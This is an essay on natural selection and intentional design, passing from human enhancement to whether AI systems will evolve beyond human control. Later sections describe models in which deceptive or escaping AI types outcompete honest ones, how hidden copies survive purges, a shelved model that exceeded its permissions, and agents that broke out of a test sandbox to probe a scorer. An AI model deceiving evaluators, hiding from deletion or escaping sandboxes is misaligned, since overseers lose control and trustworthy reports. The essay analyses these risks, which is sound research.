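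Natural selection can favour genes that someone designing people for long, healthy lives would reject, and ageing is a good example. The biologist George Williams proposed in 1957 that genes which help the young can spread even if they harm the old. If accidents and disease kill 5 percent of adults every year, whatever their age, only about 36 percent of 20-year-olds will live to 40. A gene that raises fertility at 20 by as much as it lowers it at 40 would then help every carrier who reaches 20 but harm only the third or so who reach 40, so it would spread.

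Powell and Buchanan also see the waste and suffering of natural selection as a moral reason to prefer intentional modification. If doctors could safely correct the gene for a fatal childhood disease in embryos, the disease could become rare without children dying of it generation after generation.

This argument is a strong case against treating evolution as a master engineer, but a weaker one for trusting human engineers, because a badly planned system can be harder to alter safely than a well-planned one. An electrician who finds fifty years of improvised wiring behind a wall has good reason to think the house could be wired better, but equally good reason not to start cutting. Powell and Buchanan accept that appeals to nature's wisdom contain a kernel of truth, and they call for rules of caution to guide intentional modification.

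### Why we have not evolved it already

Bostrom and Sandberg propose a rule for judging human enhancements. For the sake of argument, they treat evolution as a great engineer. When someone suggests an enhancement, they pose the "evolutionary optimality challenge", which asks why humans have not already evolved to be that way. If nobody can think of a good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

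Some of the trade-offs behind natural selection have changed. The brain makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When food was scarce, a brain that needed even more could have been dangerous, but many people today would gladly burn more calories in exchange for more mental energy. Similarly, craving sweet food and storing fat helped people survive lean times, but where a chocolate bar is always within reach, obesity and diabetes are greater dangers than starvation.

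Stimulants that let people sleep less do not pass so easily. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely do with less of it. But in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) warn that sleep has other important functions that are poorly understood. Without knowing what trade-offs evolution made over sleep, nobody can be confident that they have changed.

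Another kind of answer is that people value things that do not raise fitness. Contraception is the clearest example. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Evolution could presumably have produced a similar substance in the body. It probably did not because very compassionate people left fewer descendants, perhaps because they spared enemies who later came back or gave more help than they received. People today may want exactly those effects. Bostrom and Sandberg still insist on identifying the effect that lowers fitness, because an unidentified effect may turn out to be a serious illness.

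The last possible reason a useful trait has not evolved is that evolution could not produce it, or has not had time to. Living cells cannot make diamond tooth enamel, however useful it would be, because their chemistry is too weak. Sickle-cell anaemia shows a less obvious restriction. One copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a dangerous blood disease. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. But if both parents have one copy, each child has a 25 percent chance of inheriting none, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. Natural selection cannot change these odds, so it keeps both the gene and the disease in the population. Parents who could screen embryos could choose an embryo with one copy.

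Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge that a good answer to the challenge removes only one reason for doubt. The drug may still fail or harm the liver. In the journal version of *Breaking evolution's chains*, Powell and Buchanan object more generally to basing rules of caution on why a trait evolved. They think this approach assumes too readily that selection shaped the trait, and they consider the trait's history at best indirect evidence of what changing it would do. They would rather study how the trait develops in the body. A doctor who knows why a gene spread 50,000 years ago may still not know which organs use it today. The objection is reasonable, but a doctor can study both a trait's history and its development.

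### Orgel's second rule

Biologists have a joke that warns against overconfidence, known as Orgel's second rule: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." Francis Crick jokingly credited it to his colleague, the chemist Leslie Orgel (Salk Institute, 2007). People now use it against arguments from ignorance. If a biologist can't think how an organ could have evolved or what it is for, the biologist may be the one at fault. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the rule to describe how biologists have repeatedly discovered the purpose of natural features that had looked badly designed. DBx (2026), an economics blogger who quotes Dennett's passage, thinks the same lesson applies to markets.

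Bostrom and Sandberg present the human appendix as an organ that evolution could not get rid of. It easily becomes infected, which could be fatal before surgery, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so any lineage in which it gradually shrank would have become worse off before it became better off. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that the appendix has a limited immune function. In 2007 William Parker and colleagues at Duke University suggested that it also shelters helpful bacteria, which can repopulate the gut after severe diarrhoea. The evidence for this is mixed, and people without an appendix generally do well. But if the suggestion is right, removing everyone's appendix in a world without clean water would have been more harmful than it seemed.

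In *Ecological Engineering*, Levy (2012) worries about the psychological equivalent, arguing that human limitations often come from dispositions that are also useful. Levy thinks changing people's surroundings is likely to work better than changing their genes or giving them drugs. Someone who eats too many biscuits can stop keeping them in the house, which leaves the appetite intact for when it is needed.

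Evolution can also undo people's work. Wine growers in California planted huge areas of vines on a rootstock called AxR1, which had some resistance to an aphid-like pest. The rootstock did not change, but the pest evolved a form that thrived on it, and the growers had to replant, which cost about a billion dollars. They had made the vines uniform, so a pest that could live on one could live on all of them.

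Orgel's rule counts more heavily against some of the three answers than others. It is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that evolution could not have produced a trait, since the speaker may lack imagination. It also counts, though less, against claims that a trade-off has changed, because the old trade-off may have involved something nobody noticed. It has little force against the answer that people value different things from what evolution selects for. Evolution is good at producing organisms that leave descendants, but a couple who want two children have no reason to adopt that result as their own goal. The rule gives them reason only to check a new contraceptive for side effects.

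### More and less Darwinian processes

So far, design and natural selection have looked like two separate things, but many real processes mix them. Peter Godfrey-Smith has a way of describing the mixture. In the 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection. Some populations are paradigm cases, of the kind that can produce new and complex organisms. Others are marginal, and only roughly satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith places them in a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension is a property that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. He lists five:

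- *H*, the fidelity of heredity, or how closely offspring resemble their parents
- *V*, the abundance of variation
- *α*, competition over reproduction, or how far one individual's success in leaving offspring reduces another's
- *C*, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which is high when small changes in an organism make only small differences to its fitness
- *S*, how far differences in reproduction depend on the individuals' own features, such as the length of their legs, and not on accidents such as lightning

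If three of these dimensions are plotted as the axes of a cube, the paradigm cases are near the corner where all three are high. A population in which chance decides who reproduces would be low on *S* and therefore marginal, even if heredity were perfect. The dimensions may not be equally important. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) develops Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that competition over reproduction is a core property of the paradigm cases. On that view, Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, which have more broth than they can use, still undergo natural selection, but they are a less typical case than they would be if food were short.

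Here is a rough placing of three very different populations.

| Dimension | Wild bacteria | Crop breeding | A firm's product line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (*H*) | Very high, since most daughter cells are exact copies | High in pure lines, lower after a cross | Varies, since engineers can keep or replace any part |
| Variation (*V*) | High in large populations | Moderate, with more from crosses and radiation | Low, with only a few models at a time |
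| Competition (*α*) | High where food is short | High, since few plants supply the next seed | Moderate, since the firm can protect a weak product |
| Smoothness (*C*) | Fairly high | Fairly high | Often low, since one bad part can ruin a product |
| Dependence on own features (*S*) | Fairly high, with a lot of luck | High if the breeder measures well | Moderate, since price and advertising also matter |

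Wild bacteria are close to a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, while a line of phones is a marginal one, partly because phones do not produce other phones. Crop breeding is much closer to the bacteria, even though people direct it. A breeder who measures the yield of every plot may even make reproduction depend more on the plants' own features than it would in a meadow, where a cow might happen to eat the best plant. How much control people have over a process therefore cannot be inferred from how Darwinian it is.

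Godfrey-Smith calls his list incomplete. It includes how much variation there is, but not whether the variants are already biased towards being useful, which is especially important for design. If they are, most of the creative work happens during design, and selection does little more than remove the failures. This matters whenever people design the variants, which then compete in an open market. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have used Godfrey-Smith's dimensions to examine the evolution of AI systems.

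### When design and selection pull in opposite directions

In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from whatever changes between parents and their offspring. In words, the change in a population's average for some trait has two parts. One comes from individuals with more of the trait leaving more or fewer offspring than the rest. The other comes from offspring differing from their parents. In symbols:

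Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is its fitness, or the number of offspring it leaves, and a bar over a letter means the population average. Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative if they leave fewer. Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual, and E means the average over all parents. Multiplying Δ*z* by *w* gives parents with more offspring more weight.

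Suppose people value curiosity, and half the population has it (*z* = 1) and half lacks it (*z* = 0). Curious people have an average of 1.0 children each, and the others have 1.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, each child has one parent and would be exactly as curious as that parent if nobody intervened. But designers add 0.03 to every child's curiosity.

In a population of 100, the 50 curious people have 50 children and the other 50 have 60. Without the designers, 50 of the 110 children would be curious, so average curiosity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.455. The equation gives the same result. The average of *w* times *z* is 0.5, and the average of *w* times the average of *z* is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the covariance is −0.05. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.1 shows that selection contributes about −0.045. The designers add 0.03 to every child, so the total change is about −0.015 and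 the average falls to about 0.485.

Every child is more curious than its parent, as the designers intended, but the population is less curious than before because less curious families multiply faster. In terms of the four powers, the designers decide what each child is like, but not which families multiply.

They could hold the average steady by adding a little over 0.045 to each child instead of 0.03. Or someone could remove the difference in fitness, for example by giving curious people enough help with childcare that they had as many children as everyone else. The selection part would then be zero, and the average would rise by the full 0.03. The calculation would be the same if a breeder, rather than nature, had decided who left 1.0 offspring and who left 1.2, because the equation has no term for whether anybody chose.

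If both family lines keep their fitness and the designers go on adding 0.03 each generation, the average falls for seven generations, to about 0.43, and then rises to about 0.63 after twenty. By then, descendants of the originally curious people make up only 2.5 percent of the population, so selection has few differences left to act on. Designers who looked only at the average might conclude that they had succeeded, even though the family line that started with the trait had almost disappeared. If some parents in each generation refused the change and had more children as a result, selection would have new differences to act on, and the average might never recover.

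Price's equation accounts for changes in a population's average, but it does not explain why curious people have fewer children or predict that they will continue to. Its selection term also includes differences in reproduction that are due to luck. The equation is still a useful correction to Lewontin's summary, whose treatment of heredity Godfrey-Smith had already found troublesome. If designers added exactly as much of a trait as selection removed, the population would have variation, heredity and differences in fitness, but its average would not change.

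### Whether it matters that somebody intended it

Some 40 million years ago, a random mutation removed our ancestors' ability to make vitamin C. Nobody intended the loss, and many sailors later died of scurvy because of it. *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* discusses this example from Buchanan, who speculates about whether it would be wrong for genetic engineers to restore the ability. An engineer who did so safely would improve on what chance had done, so a change is not better merely because it is natural.

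A trait is not better merely because someone intended it. Suppose one child can make vitamin C because an engineer repaired the gene, and another can because a chance mutation repaired it. They are equally safe from scurvy, and it's hard to see why one would have more reason than the other to be glad of the ability.

Intention matters indirectly. An engineer who repairs the gene to prevent scurvy can watch for side effects and stop if the treatment harms people, and someone is accountable if it does. One beneficial mutation is no reason to expect that the next will be beneficial. So intended changes are worth having partly because people can learn from them and correct them, provided the designers have good aims and check the results. Some critics, such as the philosopher Michael Sandel, object to the pursuit of mastery itself.

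The method also affects whether the person it produces has grounds for complaint. If a doctor makes a mistake while editing an embryo's genes, the person who grows from that embryo is worse off than they would otherwise have been. If parents choose one embryo over another, the person later born would not have existed without that choice. As long as that person's life is worth living, it is hard to say the choice harmed them, even if the other embryo would have grown into someone healthier. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A designer who alters individuals therefore takes on a kind of responsibility towards them that someone who only selects embryos may not have. Parents who select an embryo can still make the world worse than it might have been.

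A few philosophers think that even organisms without feelings have interests, and that these depend on what natural selection shaped their parts to do. On this view, a plant has an interest in water because its roots evolved to absorb it. Sune Holm objects that biologists might soon build an organism from scratch that was identical to an evolved one but had no history of natural selection, and that it would be strange if only the evolved one had interests. Holm therefore bases interests on an organism's capacity to maintain itself, which both would have. John Basl replies that this would give interests to candle flames and tornadoes, which also maintain themselves for a while. He suggests that interests may still depend on some kind of selection, though not necessarily natural selection.

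## Who or what selects AI systems

Whether people control the evolution of AI depends largely on who does the selecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training an AI model, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model to do better at its tasks, to the growth of a single organism. On this comparison, evolutionary selection happens when developers choose which models to copy, customers choose which to use and regulators choose which to ban. These selectors are all people or organizations of people, so AI evolution seems to be a kind of breeding, though thousands of competing breeders may together produce something that none of them wanted.

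### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish. He reasons that competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to decide which systems survive, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

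Hendrycks supports the first premise by going through Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because an army, a bank and a person who wants help with email need different things. New systems resemble old ones, even when a developer trains them from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. Some systems also spread further than others, as web browsers do. Microsoft prevented people from removing Internet Explorer, but people still switched to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

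A dairy herd also meets Lewontin's conditions, but the farmer still controls it. Hendrycks thinks the people in charge of AI will lose control of it because of competition. He imagines a company whose AI has produced successful advertisements for a year. Checking its work costs money and has found no problems, so the company stops checking. Later it gives the system vaguer goals, access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same pay more for the same work and lose business, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems, and people's original intentions matter less and less.

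The second premise comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, and by one estimate this accounts for a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for every cub would leave fewer copies and die out. Altruism can evolve when it helps relatives or when the favour is returned, but Hendrycks doubts that either would protect humans, since AI systems that surpassed us at everything would have little need for our help. He expects AI systems with weak constraints to win in business for a similar reason. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. If the second system judges the risk well, it will sometimes make more money and never has to make less. So even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks expects other developers' systems to outcompete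 them.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not motive. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at human expense. It counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. By that standard, a spreadsheet that puts bookkeepers out of work is selfish too. With such a broad definition, it is easy to believe that competition favours selfish systems, because companies do buy machines that replace workers. But this is much weaker evidence for the alarming part of the conclusion, that competition favours systems that hide what they are doing or resist being switched off.

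In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 percent, had not formally modeled his argument with the mathematical tools that biologists and economists use all the time. Few people want a ruthless assistant, and one assumption Cowen wanted in a model is that people will, at least in the early days, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5.

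Cowen's second assumption is that people can offer an AI something like an employment contract, with rewards that depend on results. In economic theory, an employer can use such a contract to get the best possible outcome from a worker who is indifferent to risk. A worker who dislikes risk will do too little, but people might stop investing in an AI that did no work at all. The contract only works if the AI wants something that people can give or withhold. The first assumption doesn't depend on this, since people can choose among systems that want nothing.

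### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich make a point similar to Cowen's first and use it to identify a gap in Hendrycks's argument. Hendrycks's first premise relies on Lewontin's minimal definition of selection, which covers breeding, but his evidence for the second comes from lions and parasites, whose reproduction nobody controls. Even if AI systems undergo selection in the broad sense, it doesn't follow that they will acquire the traits typical of wild animals.

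Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. People have controlled dogs much more closely, and have often killed dogs that attacked humans or at least kept them from breeding, so meekness and obedience raised a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in much the same position as dogs. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-4 and GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models. Those people had strong reason to reject any model that showed signs of deceit or power-seeking.

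Human selection can favor docile AI, but only if the people selecting want docility. Some people breed dogs for fighting, and an army might similarly choose whichever AI is most lethal. Boudry and Friederich would still call that AI domesticated, since people would control its reproduction, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

They also consider Hendrycks's claim that competition will push safety aside. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, governments regulate it, and an accident can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to produce cheaper and more dangerous reactors.

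These examples show that competition need not make a technology dangerous, but they depend on the harm being easy to see and damaging to whoever caused it. Airline passengers have a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash. Someone who uses an AI to run a business, however, may benefit from its willingness to mislead other people, who don't choose which AI the business buys. Regulation would therefore have to prevent more of the harm, and Boudry and Friederich accept that regulating AI may be harder than regulating reactors, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many more ways.

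A further difficulty is that developers do not fully understand how their models work. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though they also note that breeders have sometimes accidentally produced poisonous potatoes. A breeder who doesn't know how a plant works can still choose among plants, but may get other traits along with the one they wanted.

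Boudry and Friederich concede that Hendrycks would be right about AI systems that "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision. If such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, those that resisted being switched off would leave more copies. Boudry and Friederich agree that this could be a grave danger.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems outside human control might not evolve blindly either. Highly intelligent systems could plan their own successors, and they ask whether such systems would not be "masters of their own fate". This weakens the comparison with lions, but humanity still wouldn't be directing its own evolution, because people lose control just as completely when machines choose their successors with great foresight as when nobody chooses.

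### Models of selection by people

Several models from 2026 supply some of what Cowen had asked for. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people inspect AI systems and restrict the copying of those they judge to be self-directed. A self-directed system leaves *m*(1 − *π*) offspring and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*), where *m* is the number either would leave without losses, *π* is the fraction lost to the penalty for self-direction, and *c* is the fraction lost by behaving in ways that benefit humans. Aligned systems leave more offspring whenever *π* is greater than *c*. If *m* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, each aligned system leaves eight offspring and each self-directed one leaves five.

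This supports Boudry and Friederich, as long as good behaviour is the only way to avoid the penalty. The model therefore adds two more heritable types, display and escape. A display system looks beneficial to the people who inspect it, while an escape system gets out of their reach. If putting on a display reduces fitness by only 0.1, display systems will have nine offspring each and will soon outnumber the honest ones. A larger penalty would not change this, because display systems never incur it.

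*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems that design their own descendants while people allocate resources among them. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness beyond what it gains from real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. For example, a model that gets eight points for ability and two for fooling its evaluators beats an honest model that gets nine for ability. The systems would become more capable, which might look like success, but also more deceptive.

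Better tests help, but they need to be very good. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of beliefs, each with an alignment test score and a true value, meaning its actual impact. Even when the two had a 0.8 correlation, some deceptive beliefs could take over the population. A rough calculation makes this less surprising. If scores and true values both follow a bell curve with that correlation, about one in eleven beliefs that score one standard deviation above average will actually be worse than average. Each round of selection is another chance for one of them to be picked. Eicher significantly reduced deception only by combining evaluators that improved, tests that adapted and continuing mutation.

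Selection can also produce unwanted traits that it does not directly reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), groups of 20 AI agents answered arithmetic problems for money, and new agents replaced those that went bankrupt. Each agent was a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with slightly different written instructions. One version of the market favoured accurate answers and another favoured short ones. The agents evolved undesirable traits that neither market directly rewarded, because those traits were linked to ones that earned money. Biologists call these correlated traits, and the poisonous potato is a similar case.

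None of this shows how strongly real developers select for deception. The market experiment was designed to demonstrate correlated traits, and a model in which deception raises fitness will favour deception. But the models do make the disagreement with Boudry and Friederich more precise. Breeding for docility works if breeders can tell docile systems from those that merely seem docile, and can stop systems that aren't docile from reproducing.

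### "Evolvable AI"

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes.

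Tierra is their example of an ecosystem. The biologist Tom Ray created it in the early 1990s as a population of small computer programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray didn't specify what the programs should become. Parasites soon evolved in the form of shorter programs that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Tierra's programs had virtually no intelligence, so cheating evidently doesn't require it. They also ran inside a closed virtual computer that Ray could turn off.

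The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It is named after a hypothetical machine that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed decades ago. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that Schmidhuber's machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. It picks an agent from the archive, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Versions that do well can become parents of later versions. Because the agents' job is to write code, an agent that gets better at its job may also get better at making the next agent.

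Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that systems of this kind are edging closer to an ecosystem. In Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*|Boudry

On this view, it is still a breeder scenario, because people chose the programming problems that decide which agents reproduce, and none of the agents copies itself in the wild. Of the four powers, the machine makes the variants and passes on their code, while people set the standard for keeping them and can stop the process.

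Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that unless control of an evolving population is perfect, it selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an escaped AI are running and ten of them can hide from every purge. If a security team deletes 99.99 percent of the others, about 100 ordinary copies survive along with the ten hidden ones, raising the hidden copies' share from one in 100,000 to one in eleven. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again, an equally effective second purge will leave about 91 ordinary copies and 91,000 hidden ones.

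The calculation assumes that the ability to hide is heritable and that the survivors have time to multiply. If no copy could hide and the team purged copies faster than the survivors could recover, the population would die out. Smallpox died out, but it is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated so far.

The three researchers think an AI could be dangerous without being smarter than people. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. They suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that life has gone through only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, so this is a very large claim to base on trends in software.

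### The exchange with Boudry

Boudry answered the paper at length in an essay, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He sent a condensed version to PNAS, which published it with a short response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), dated 2 July. Boudry then continued the argument on his blog.

The PNAS paper objects that the domestication view assumes central control over selection. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify, after which users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and a criminal for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry replies that breeding doesn't require central control. Medieval farmers developed their crops without a central plan,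 and dog owners have bred dogs in so many directions that no single type took over. If a platform selects an addictive AI, he blames the platform's desire for profit, just as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

Boudry is right that selection by many people is not blind like selection among lions, but someone can be to blame for each step without anyone controlling the outcome. Having a variety of AI systems also offers little protection if one dangerous kind can do serious harm. Developers who release a downloadable model give up the power to stop its spread, because they cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. A dog breeder who regrets a new breed has a similar problem, but dogs multiply far more slowly than copies of a model.

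Another disagreement is over whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. Farmers selected animals for milk, meat or coat colour, none of which helped the animals escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people's superior cognitive ability is what lets them control other species. Boudry answers that programmers have been improving chess computers for decades, and that these now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

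Chess computers show that ability in one field need not bring a desire for power, but they are a less reassuring guide to systems that developers select for general ability. A chess program cannot learn about its operators, however good it becomes, so nobody has to worry about its inclinations. An AI that can write software, plan a long project and predict how customers will react has many of the skills it would need to get around its supervisors. It might never use them that way, but its supervisors' control would depend on its inclinations.

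The two sides also disagree about deception. The PNAS paper said that AI models already show deceptive competence, which makes it harder for selectors to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks that what looks like deception is mostly storytelling. Language models learn from text written by people, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as a model in a romance will declare its love. In Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*|his second essay

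He adds that a moth gains from deceptive markings because its genes spread if the deception works, while a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

That claim fits poorly with the first essay, where he says that deception lowers an AI's fitness because companies respond by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, a model's future does depend partly on whether people notice its deception, because only the deception they catch is a disadvantage. Boudry might answer that companies select training methods and model settings, not whole systems with interests of their own. But selection needs only a heritable difference that affects what gets copied, and the moth's genes, as he says himself, have no intentions either.

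Boudry and Friederich also objected that an AI would have to be selfish before it had any reason to deceive its breeders, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolves. This is a good objection to accounts in which selection alone produces these traits. It has less force if training on human text produces some deceptive behaviour to begin with, since selection would then only have to preserve it. Müller and colleagues reply roughly along these lines, saying that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They also argue that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures.

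### A model that OpenAI held back

A prominent case soon tested Boudry's claim that companies select against unwanted behaviour. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

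This can be read as successful domestication. OpenAI found an unwanted trait in a model and chose not to release the model, much as a breeder chooses not to breed an animal with an unwanted trait. OpenAI did so in a fiercely competitive market, which counts against the strongest version of Hendrycks's first premise, under which competition would have forced the release anyway.

The decision is also evidence that the trait arises. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want a model that exceeded its permissions, yet a new version of its most advanced product line did so. Dog breeders still get the occasional aggressive puppy after thousands of years, but they can cope because biting is easy to notice. The decision does not show how many models with a milder or better hidden form of the trait have passed their tests.

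Both readings are interpretations of one commercial decision, known mainly through press reports. Shelving a model is also less final than keeping a dog from breeding, because OpenAI can reuse the data and training methods behind GPT-6.1 Astra, which Hendrycks would count as inheritance. OpenAI's next steps will therefore matter more than the delay. If it finds out why the model exceeded its permissions and removes the cause, it will have selected for obedience, but if it only retrains the model until it passes the tests, it may have selected for passing them.

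### How near the danger is

Boudry and his critics disagree about how much stands in the way of AI systems evolving in the wild, though neither side claims that this is already happening. Several studies have found that current AI systems can copy themselves, sometimes without authorization. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve, but they argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

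Evolution requires variation as well as copying. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without evolving because the copies do not vary. An AI that can rewrite its own code could supply the variation, so this barrier is weaker for AI agents than for ordinary viruses.

A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay thought events had already made its argument out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader described this as functional self-preservation and replication. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. The agents escaped human control for a time, which is serious, but an escape does not by itself start a lineage whose members inherit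 the tricks that worked.

Müller and colleagues want governments to act before anyone knows how near the danger is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may deserve special treatment. Both sides would still restrict AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, while Müller and colleagues go further and want all AI reproduction under central human control.

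Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, but he doubts that this would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Obedient AI systems could also help hunt down the feral ones. One of his readers suggested that feral AI might keep some of its old docility, just as feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them.

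Parasites are a less comforting precedent than Boudry suggests. Long-standing pairs of parasite and host are the ones in which both survived, and a newly arrived parasite can be much deadlier. A fungus that people carried around the world has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction. Boudry mentions that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, but he attributes this to our being much cleverer than they were. A feral AI would face clever opponents, including other AI systems, so the outcome depends heavily on whether those systems are as docile as they seem.

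Müller and colleagues support their sense of urgency partly by noting that experts from different fields share the same intuition, and Boudry's confidence rests largely on analogies with dogs and viruses. Neither the intuition nor the analogies are measurements, and Rana and Singh (2026), responding to the PNAS paper in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a system had become evolvable enough to need controls.

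## Who designs the next generation of minds

AI systems can learn to design and choose other AI systems, so AI developers, unlike dog breeders, have to worry that the systems they develop will take over this work.

The British mathematician I. J. Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by claiming that man's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under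 control", a condition that Estep (2026) quotes in *Instrumental succession*.

An intelligence explosion also requires each machine to design its successor faster than it was itself designed, even though better machines may be harder to design. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor. If each generation needs only 80 percent as long as the one before, all the later generations would arrive within five years, however many there were. Something other than design time, such as the supply of chips, would then limit progress. If each generation needs 10 percent longer than the one before, ten generations take about 16 years and progress keeps slowing down.

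Even if a machine met Good's condition by telling people how to control it, they would need some reason to trust the answer. They might be able to test the controls it proposed, but the controls could pass those tests and still leave the machine a way around them.

Good (1959) had earlier written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is different from making them docile. A machine with this aim might overrule people for their own good, while a docile machine would let them make their own mistakes.

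### Four levels of delegation

People can hand over the design of AI systems to a greater or lesser extent. There are four levels of delegation:

- carrying out a design, such as writing the code for an experiment that someone else has specified;
- proposing designs, such as suggesting which experiments to run;
- judging them, which includes deciding whether a result is real and whether a new model is fit to release;
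- setting the aims, or deciding what a better model should be better at.

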